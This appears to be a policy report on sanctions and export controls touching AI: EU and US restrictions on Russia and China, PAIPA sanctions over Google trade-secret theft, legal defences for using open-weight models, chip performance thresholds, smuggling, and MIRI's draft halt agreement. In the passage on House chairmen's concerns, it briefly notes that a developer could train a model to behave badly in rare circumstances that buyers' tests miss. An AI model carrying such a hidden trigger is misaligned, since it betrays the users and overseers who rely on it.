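Russian companies had ways around the EU ban before the Council adopted it. T-Bank, one of Russia's largest banks, released language models in 2024 that it had built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In February 2025 Yandex, Russia's main search company, said it had used Qwen's weights as the starting point for training its larger YandexGPT 5 model. These cases show that a Russian firm denied access to a European model could already download a capable replacement and adapt it. Because both predate the ban, they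 are not evidence that it pushed anyone towards Chinese models.

The ban also removed less access than its wording suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic already left Russia off their lists of supported countries before it took effect, and most leading hosted models are American or Chinese. EU law does not bind a Chinese provider that serves Russian customers from China. The ban probably mattered most for rented GPUs, since European cloud companies have many of them and Russian firms have trouble importing their own. This is a guess, because there seem to be no public figures on how much computing Russian customers rented in Europe before November 2025.

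### The American software ban of 2024

The United States restricted business software and cloud services for Russia more than a year before the EU's AI ban. OFAC announced its measure on 12 June 2024, and it took effect that September. It prohibits Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services. It also prohibits IT support and cloud services for enterprise management software, such as programs for accounts, customers and supply chains, and for design and manufacturing software. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce also began requiring export licences for the programs themselves.

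OFAC's ban excludes services to Russian entities that Americans own or control, services for winding down or selling foreign-owned businesses in Russia, and services for software that Commerce permits or would permit. These exclusions apply automatically, so an American parent company can support its Moscow subsidiary without an application, while a European parent needs a permit. Commerce also exempted customers that work exclusively in medicine or agriculture, and OFAC's software exclusion extends this exemption to cloud services.

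The American measure does not mention AI. It probably would not cover a ready-made hosted model that detects wheat rust, because the model neither manages an enterprise nor designs a product. But an American company that built the model to a Russian customer's order would be supplying IT design services. Sales software is covered whether or not it includes a chatbot. The EU has had a similar ban on business software since December 2023, and the emergency exemption does apply to that ban. In a flood, a European supplier could therefore provide a Russian relief organisation with warehouse management software immediately, but would have to wait for a permit before giving it access to a model that predicts where the water will go.

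## US sanctions on Chinese AI companies in 2026

On 19 October 2026 the United States froze the assets of five Chinese companies over stolen AI technology. While the EU's ban limits what Russian customers may get from European AI providers, a freeze on an AI developer also affects people elsewhere who use its products. None of the five companies seems to supply a model that many Americans use, but the law and licences behind the freeze give a fair idea of what would happen to users if one did.

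### Theft as the ground

The US Justice Department alleged that Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's material on chips and systems for AI computing while he worked there as an engineer. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to develop software that speeds up machine learning. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that he then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture firm with a programme for start-ups, and cited his experience with Google's internal systems. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

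In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and he received 12 months in prison.

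The legal basis for the sanctions was the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). It requires the president to report each year on foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must have contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be likely to cause one. The president must then impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on each company in the report, unless he waives them in the national interest.

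Companies can also be sanctioned for giving significant financial support to a theft. The State Department accused Zhisuan of engaging in or benefiting from the theft, and listed MiraclePlus for providing seed money. EconoTimes points out that this does not establish that MiraclePlus took anything from Google. The other three listed companies are two MiraclePlus investment funds and an affiliated partnership.

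None of these tests depends on how capable an AI system is. Zhisuan didn't need a working product to qualify, while a Chinese laboratory that trained the world's strongest model by its own methods would fall outside the Act. The first companies sanctioned under it, in February 2026, were a Russian dealer in hacking tools and its affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, neither of them connected to frontier AI, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

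The State Department said that Ding had promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's "superintelligence infrastructure technology". Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the department's phrase probably means only the chips and software that run AI.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. It promised "necessary measures" without specifying any, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). A day later the ministry protested the sanctions again, along with a US order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

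### What the freeze covers

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five sanctions for each company: an asset freeze and bans on foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers, large American investments in the company's shares or debt, and loans from US financial institutions of more than $10 million in a year. The loan ban exempts borrowers whose work relieves human suffering.

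OFAC put the companies on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is separate from its main list of blocked persons. A business that screens customers only against the main list would miss them.

MiraclePlus invests in many young companies, and some of them may well make useful narrow AI. Suppose MiraclePlus owns 7 percent of a start-up that detects crop disease. The start-up is not blocked, because blocked persons own less than half of it, so an American farm supplier could still buy its service. An American investor could also put money into the start-up, but could not buy MiraclePlus's shares. If MiraclePlus owned 50 percent, the start-up would be blocked too, even if it had never had access to Google's documents.

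### The two general licences

OFAC issued two general licences with the listings. License 1 authorises transactions already permitted under OFAC's cyber sanctions rules, which deal with hacking and similar attacks. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, those rules permit certain legal services and payment for them from funds outside the United States, emergency medical care, official business of the US government and certain international organisations, and support for the work of NGOs. They also permit some routine handling of blocked accounts, such as normal bank charges.

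The cyber rules also adopted OFAC's December 2022 permissions for food and medicine, but these cover only a blocked individual's personal use, so they don't help companies. License 1 lets Zhisuan hire an American lawyer to contest its listing, but it would not let a clinic buy diagnostic software from a MiraclePlus company.

License 2 allows transactions ordinarily necessary to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus, its three affiliates and companies they majority-own. It expires at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 19 January 2027, 92 days after the listings. It does not cover Zhisuan, presumably because OFAC expected a small start-up to have fewer business partners with contracts to end than a venture firm. The wind-down period is about six times as long as the one Americans got in August for dealings under five suspended Iran licences.

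Neither licence is specifically for a useful product of the listed companies, but OFAC sometimes issues licences of that kind. OFAC's *Sanctions related to significant malicious cyber enabled activities* includes an April 2026 general licence for certain transactions involving Anco Water Supply that relate to treating and distributing drinking water. OFAC could issue a similar licence for an X-ray reader if it blocked the company that made it.

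### Whether a model is a good

The Act has one large exception, which is that the president may not use the Act to impose sanctions on imports of goods. OFAC's freeze on the five companies therefore excludes those imports. If a listed company made phones, Americans could still buy them.

Congress defined a good as "any article, natural or manmade substance, material, supply, or manufactured product", and excluded technical data. It seems to have taken this definition almost word for word from the Export Administration Act of 1979. The older law counted computer software as "technology", which it defined separately from goods. This suggests that Congress did not mean to count software as a good.

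A court decision on a different law points to the same conclusion. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in the trade statute meant material things, so the commission could not block digital models of patients' teeth that a company in Pakistan sent to Texas over the internet.

Hosted access to a model is a service, so it is even less like a good than a download is. On this reading, the exception probably protects an X-ray machine with a diagnostic model built in, but not a download of the same model or a subscription to it. The exception for goods would therefore make a poor exemption for narrow AI, because it would depend on how the model is delivered, even though the risk is much the same in all three cases.

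Paying for imported goods is also a problem, because OFAC lists the bans on bank transfers and foreign exchange without repeating the exception for goods. An importer could argue that blocking payment for a machine amounts to a sanction on importing it. That argument seems right, but the importer's bank might not want to be the first to rely on it.

### Threats over distillation

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese companies for distilling American models. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry called the accusations unfounded, accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

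The United States doesn't seem to have sanctioned anyone for distillation alone since then. The October listings are based on copied documents, which makes them a much easier case under the Act. Congress took the Act's definition of a trade secret from criminal law, where the term covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a company sells to millions of customers are hard to fit into this definition. Under the same criminal statute, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret.

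The Treasury would have a better argument against a laboratory that opened accounts under false names to extract something the developer tries to hide, such as a model's full reasoning, because the statute counts misrepresentation as improper. It could also avoid the question by asking the president for a new emergency order or leaving the matter to the Commerce Department's export rules.

A successful case over distillation could affect far more people than the October listings, because some of the accused companies publish open-weight models that American businesses already use.

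### Models as informational materials

The first legal defence for those businesses would be the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, partly because OFAC had read it narrowly. It bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks.

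The exemption probably applies to freezes under the trade-secrets law. Congress told the president to block companies' property using powers from the section of the emergency powers law that contains the exemption, so the limits in that section should apply too. The ban on bank transfers is in a separate paragraph that does not refer to the emergency powers law, so a user who downloads a model for free is at less legal risk than one who pays for the same file.

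It is less clear whether a model counts as informational material. A set of weights is a finished file of numbers that developers often publish with a research paper for anyone to copy and study. Two federal judges also read the exemption broadly in 2020, when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have affected the videos that users shared.

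But people watch videos to learn or be entertained, whereas a hospital runs a model to get work done. In 2011 another federal court upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold planning software to Iranian companies and relied on the exemption. It accepted OFAC's rule that the exemption covers only material that already exists in full. Published weights would meet that rule, but a model adapted for a customer or answers from a hosted model would not.

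### Van Loon and code that nobody owns

A second defence comes from a lawsuit over Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. The Treasury blocked Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Six users, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled on 26 November 2024 for users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash who had challenged the sanctions on it. Sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that property must be something a person can own. The developers had permanently given up control of the mixer's main programs in 2020. Since then nobody could change them, remove them or stop others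 from using them, so nobody owned them. The judges also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, because a contract needs a second party and the programs were only tools that someone might use to provide a service.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, and a month later a federal judge in Texas declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. In August 2025 a jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to break sanctions.

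A published model resembles these programs in that the developer cannot change, recall or switch off copies people have already downloaded. But the developer may still hold a copyright in the weights and usually attaches a licence, and OFAC's rules count both as property. It is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training run produces. A court could find that the licence gives a sanctioned company an interest in a copy on someone else's computer, or that the company has no such interest. The ruling also binds lower courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

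### A hospital in Ohio

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes an open-weight model that reads chest X-rays, and OFAC freezes the developer's assets after an Ohio hospital has used the model for a year. The hospital could most likely keep running its copy on its own servers, because it sends the developer nothing and both defences are strong for a finished file it already has.

Downloading the file again after the freeze is a little riskier, especially from the developer's own website, but it should still qualify if weights count as informational material. An American cloud company that runs the model and charges the hospital for access is providing its own service, but it would have to check that the model's licence does not require it to share revenue with the developer.

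The freeze almost certainly forbids the hospital from sending its X-rays to the developer's server instead, even if the service is free and a radiologist might see no difference between the hosted model and the copy. The hospital would also have to cancel any contract for maintenance or custom training.

### Whether to permit such use

A report published in November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees suggests that a broad ban would affect many businesses. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years.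 A three-month wind-down licence like the one for MiraclePlus would be far too short.

The same report can also support allowing continued use. A company that runs a free model on its own computers pays the developer nothing and sends it no data, so a ban would mostly hurt the user. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to find files on private servers. According to China's commerce ministry, which has an interest in publicising this, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

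The argument against allowing free use is that it still helps the developer. A popular model attracts investors, recruits and customers for the paid versions, and outside programmers publish improvements that the developer can adopt. If the model contains stolen technology, its users also help the developer profit from the theft. The House chairmen were more concerned about security. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that a buyer's tests would probably miss, and a company that had built its products on the model could not replace it quickly.

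The case for permitting use seems stronger for narrow models. If Ohio doctors use a Chinese lab's X-ray reader, the lab gains some goodwill but very little help towards building a frontier model. The model does pose a security risk, but a hospital can reduce it by keeping the model off the internet and comparing its readings with a radiologist's.

Strong general models are different, because a halt coalition might want to stop people from using or building on them at all, whoever published them. A freeze wouldn't do that, because it restricts dealings with a particular company, and someone with a copy of the weights no longer needs to deal with the company. The coalition's members would need laws restricting use of the models. Congress took this route with TikTok in 2024, when it passed a statute that did not depend on emergency powers, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The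 House chairmen's milder proposal would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure but leave other companies free to use them.

An exemption for narrow models could let anyone run, host and adapt a published model, provided that the sanctioned developer receives no payment or services. Regulators would need to decide separately whether to allow updates. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, it let existing customers keep the program but stopped updates about a hundred days later. That was reasonable because customers could replace the software in an afternoon. A hospital might need months to test a new model for reading X-rays, and without updates, known faults in its current model would go unfixed during that time.

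## Exceptions in US export controls on AI chips

Unlike an asset freeze, which restricts dealings with one company whatever it makes, export controls restrict a type of goods for every buyer in the target country. The United States has used them against Chinese AI since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for the fastest AI chips. The Bureau wanted to keep those chips from Chinese developers without restricting the rest of the computer trade. It has since changed which chips are restricted several times, and most of the exceptions it has tried depend on a numerical limit.

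### Total Processing Performance

That number, Total Processing Performance (TPP), measures how fast a chip can do multiply-accumulate operations, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most of the computation in neural networks consists of these operations.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The factor of 2 accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each operation. Bit length is the size of the numbers used. An exporter calculates TPP for every number format the chip supports, adds the results across all the processing units on the chip, and takes the highest total. TPP includes the short formats that AI relies on, while the cap on laptops for Iran excludes them.

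Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market from the same design, but with many of its arithmetic units disabled. It can do 74 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368.

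A chip with a TPP under 4,800 can still need a licence because of its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small, efficient ones. The strictest tier also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit and its density is slightly below the 3.2 limit, which is very unlikely to be an accident.

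Nvidia had done much the same with the first version of the control, which applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100 but slower links, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had dropped the test for links and introduced the present thresholds, which took effect in November 2023. It did so partly to simplify the calculation, after a commenter warned that firms unable to follow the first version would "over-comply" and refuse legal sales.

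TPP also leaves out memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word it writes, so the speed of its memory often matters more than its arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 about 3,350. The H20 could therefore run a chatbot for one user about as quickly as the H100, even though its TPP is only 15 percent as high. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need licences for the H20, citing the speed of the chip's memory and links. Three months later the government said that Nvidia could resume sales, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

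### Exceptions for consumers, small buyers and trusted sites

The Bureau has used several methods to let lower-risk sales through. In the table, the reasons are the government's own.

| Exception | Limit | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics cards (2023) | TPP below 4,800, for cards that the maker does not design or market for data centres | Leave consumer products alone | In force |
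| Notified Advanced Computing (2023) | Consumer cards at or above 4,800 and data-centre chips in the lower tier, with 25 days' notice to the Bureau | See where such chips go | Took effect |
| Approved data centres (2024) | Sites that pass a security review in advance | Secure the sites and cut the number of licences | Took effect |
| Low Processing Performance (2025) | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, outside embargoed countries | Spare small buyers with plainly harmless purposes | Never enforced |

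The test for consumer cards depends partly on how the maker advertises them, so the maker can influence the result. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for gaming computers, has a TPP of about 5,285. Within weeks of the new limits taking effect, Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707. This was about a tenth lower, but games ran only about 5 percent slower. Cluster builders can buy the same card in bulk, and Chinese workshops have reportedly rebuilt such cards to fit into servers. A cluster of gaming cards is slower and less reliable than one built from data-centre chips, which limits the damage to the controls but does not prevent it.

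The notified exception gives the Bureau 25 days to decide whether a sale can go ahead without a licence. It predates the larger rule that the Bureau repealed in November 2026, so the repeal should have left it in place. Its deadline resembles the UN's deadlines for Iraq, except that only one government has to decide.

According to the trade-law briefing *Export License Exception Expanded*, the Bureau extended its existing programme for trusted buyers to data centres from 2 October 2024. A data centre has to show only once that it meets the physical and computer security standards, and American exporters can then send it designated items under one general authorisation. This suits a hospital group that rents computing from a large local provider, since the provider does the paperwork, but a single clinic with its own server could hardly justify the cost of qualifying.

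The exception for low processing performance comes closest to what a halt coalition would want for hospitals. The Biden White House said that the exception would cover most chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Buyers would not have had to prove that their purpose was harmless, because the government treated a small order as sufficient evidence of that.

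The limit of 26.9 million TPP was generous, though, since it allowed about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Running at full speed, these chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit that MIRI suggests, in just under seven days. The government had much larger models in mind when it called such orders small.

### The "AI diffusion" rule and its control on model weights

The Low Processing Performance exception was part of the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which the Bureau issued in January 2025. According to the briefing *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the framework aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and Britain, could have imported chips without a quota. Embargoed countries such as China would have remained under a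 presumption of denial. Every other country would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more available through approved data centres.

The scheme also introduced the first US export control on the trained parameters of AI models, under classification 4E091. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would take almost four months to perform that many operations.

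The Bureau excluded open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer who was refused one could download an open model as good. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a stronger open model, even if no official had decided that the newly excluded models were safe.

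For narrow AI, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has an advantage over the EU's ban on AI services. Almost no specialised model comes near it, so a vendor could export a model that reads X-rays without having to show that it was medical, narrow or beneficial. The threshold is much less effective against distillation, which takes relatively little computation. The control also applied only to copies of the parameters, so a foreign customer could still have queried a controlled model over the internet.

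None of this ever came into operation. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the scheme, but the Bureau announced that month that it would not enforce it. It formally repealed the scheme on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau removed the classification for model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept one for the manufacture of advanced chips. As of December 2026, the United States therefore has no export control aimed specifically at model weights.

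In the eighteen months between the announcement and the repeal, some companies thought that non-enforcement also lifted a requirement, dating from November 2023, for a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau told them that the requirement still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If a halt coalition suspended part of an exemption without saying what remained, some sellers would over-comply by refusing lawful sales, and others would make banned ones.

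### The terms for selling H200s to China

No single scheme replaced the diffusion rule. Under one part of the present system, in effect since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial as it did before. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

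The limit on total processing performance (TPP) is far above the 4,800 at which controls begin. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The Bureau named both chips as examples and seems to have set the limits to fit them, much as Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. The new limits also cover memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits had left out, making the H20 controversial.

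An exporter has to meet several conditions to get case-by-case review:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before export.
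- The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users located in, or belonging to companies from, eight places that include China, Russia and Iran.

The rules on military end uses still apply. But these conditions don't stop a civilian laboratory from training a frontier model, and a Chinese weather service would have to file the same application as the laboratory. The volume cap is set relative to American purchases because the Bureau wanted to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's. If American purchases double, the quantity that China may buy doubles too. A halt coalition worried about a non-party's total computing capacity would need an absolute limit.

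The terms also fit the H20 badly, because Nvidia made it for China and has no significant American sales of it. On a literal reading, half of the American quantity is therefore close to zero. But the H20 requires a licence because of instructions the government gave Nvidia in 2025, so the Bureau can presumably handle it separately. Chinese regulators had in any case discouraged companies from buying the chip.

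Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China had begun to require its own import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. This seems inconsistent with the January policy, under which the Bureau still presumes it will deny licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

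Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If these were all H200s, at a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Even 80,000 H200s, connected in one cluster and running at full speed, could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

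On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped selling H200 chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government had collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips by routing them through the United States, and that Beijing had refused most deliveries to build demand for Chinese chips. The licensing terms remain in place, so sales could resume if Nvidia and both governments wanted them to.

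A case-by-case policy also depends on the officials who apply it. In November, three people told reporters that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The tariff also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. A halt agreement that let members license their own companies' exports would expose licensing decisions to the same pressures.

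### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia, because the law covered hardware and the chip never entered China. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

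The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already served them must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

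"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, in one data centre or in several that operate as one. Small users fall below this threshold whatever they use the chips for. The Novosibirsk firm that wanted eight H100s to fine-tune a model for reading invoices would reach about 1 percent of it, although the EU's ban would stop the firm from renting even one H100 in Finland.

The threshold allows training runs large enough to worry MIRI, since 758 H100s at full speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. A customer might also be able to rent from several operators with unlinked data centres, because the Bureau adds up computing power only within one site or a connected group. Training one large model across separate providers is slow and awkward, but a laboratory can use them for smaller experiments and for running models.

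The Bureau also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a security threat. This is the closest the chip controls come to an exemption for narrow AI, and the Bureau defined it by what the system does. It did not add similar exemptions for medicine, weather or farming. The Bureau probably exempted recommender systems because Chinese shopping and video companies rent many chips for them, so a ban would have been expensive for the data centres.

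This exemption is difficult to police because it depends on how the chips are used, which is also what makes it valuable. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops general AI models. A data centre in Singapore might rent it 5,000 chips for recommendations, and the same chips could train a language model overnight. A change of use can trigger the licence requirement, but the data centre's operator has to notice it first.

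Alongside the cloud rule, the Bureau began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian hospital that buys a server with eight H100s now needs a licence from Washington, while an American cloud company in the same country can import thousands without one. The small-order exception in the diffusion rule would have covered the hospital's purchase.

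### Smuggling and enforcement

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court records, resellers' advertisements and interviews. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large training run if one laboratory had them all.

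Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. This is limited evidence of smuggling because, as export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens points out, some of the training may have taken place in data centres outside China, where renting the chips could be legal until November 2026. The new rule should make legal renting abroad a less likely explanation in future.

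Since 2025, American prosecutors have brought a series of cases against defendants who allegedly used false customs papers, shell companies or buyers in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips, or under 4 percent of the think tank's middle estimate for a single year. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, and House Democrats have asked for records on how the government handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

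In end-use checks, Bureau officials visit some buyers to see whether the goods are at the declared location. In recent years the Bureau has made somewhat more than a thousand checks a year worldwide, for everything it controls, including machine tools and chemicals. As of 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The 140,000 chips in the middle estimate would fill 17,500 servers of eight chips each, so one officer could not have inspected more than a small part of that trade.

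These figures suggest that the controls make frontier AI development in China slower and more expensive but do not stop it. If a laboratory can get thousands of chips from smugglers, it gains little by posing as a hospital, so a generous exemption for hospitals adds little risk. As the rest of the control improves, laboratories will have more reason to misuse the exemption.

### Weather models and frontier models

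GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts ten days of global weather in under a minute on a single chip. Google DeepMind trained it in about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each of which can do at most 275 trillion operations per second. That is at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 percent of MIRI's limit. One server with eight H100s could do the same training in about a month.

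A Chinese weather service would need an individual licence for a server whose chips each have a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. Before April 2025, a Chinese frontier laboratory could have bought any number of H20s without a licence. About seven H20s match one H100 in arithmetic, and analysts expected Nvidia to sell around a million H20s in China in 2024, equivalent to some 150,000 H100s. The limit on each chip therefore put more paperwork on the weather service than on the frontier laboratory. Customs officers could enforce the limit by looking up the TPP of the model number on the box, but the model number does not show what the buyer will use the chip for.

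A limit on each buyer's total computing power separates the two cases better, and MIRI's draft agreement also limits the size of clusters. A buyer could have at most about 32 H100s, with a combined TPP of roughly 500,000, if a run of 10²⁴ FLOP had to take at least a year at top speed. The weather service could train GraphCast on 32 H100s in about eight days. The small-order limit of 2025 was more than 50 times as high, and the present cloud threshold is about 24 times as high, because the Bureau was trying to slow the largest projects and had no plan to halt training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

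An official would then have to add up chips across subsidiaries, resellers and rented servers, which is much harder than reading a label. A limit of 32 chips would also do little to restrict the use of existing models. Those chips, in four servers, can run a large open-weight model trained by someone else, including one that writes training code. To find out whether the chips are being used for weather forecasting instead, an inspector would have to check what they are running. The American controls rely mostly on the customer's word and the supplier's own checks for this.

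## Narrow AI in the draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The American chip controls mostly rely on customers' own statements about how they use their chips, while the draft agreement from MIRI would have inspectors check. MIRI, an institute in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the text in November 2025 as an example of what governments could sign if they decided to halt work towards superintelligence. It has fifteen articles with commentary. No government has adopted it, and MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

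The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, in which each member would have a veto. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, oversee training runs and update the definitions. The council would appoint the Director-General who runs this body.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and lets developers do smaller runs without telling anyone. An operation on an 8-bit or 16-bit number counts as one FLOP and an operation on a 32-bit number counts as two, so developers can't get under a threshold by using numbers shorter than 16 bits.

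To get approval, the developer's government must give the technical body access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and agree in writing before the run starts. They check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Once the run is under way, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause training. A drug company training a mid-sized model of protein structures would therefore have to show its proprietary data to officials of two governments. MIRI tries to protect the data by having access logged and forbidding inspectors to take any of it away.

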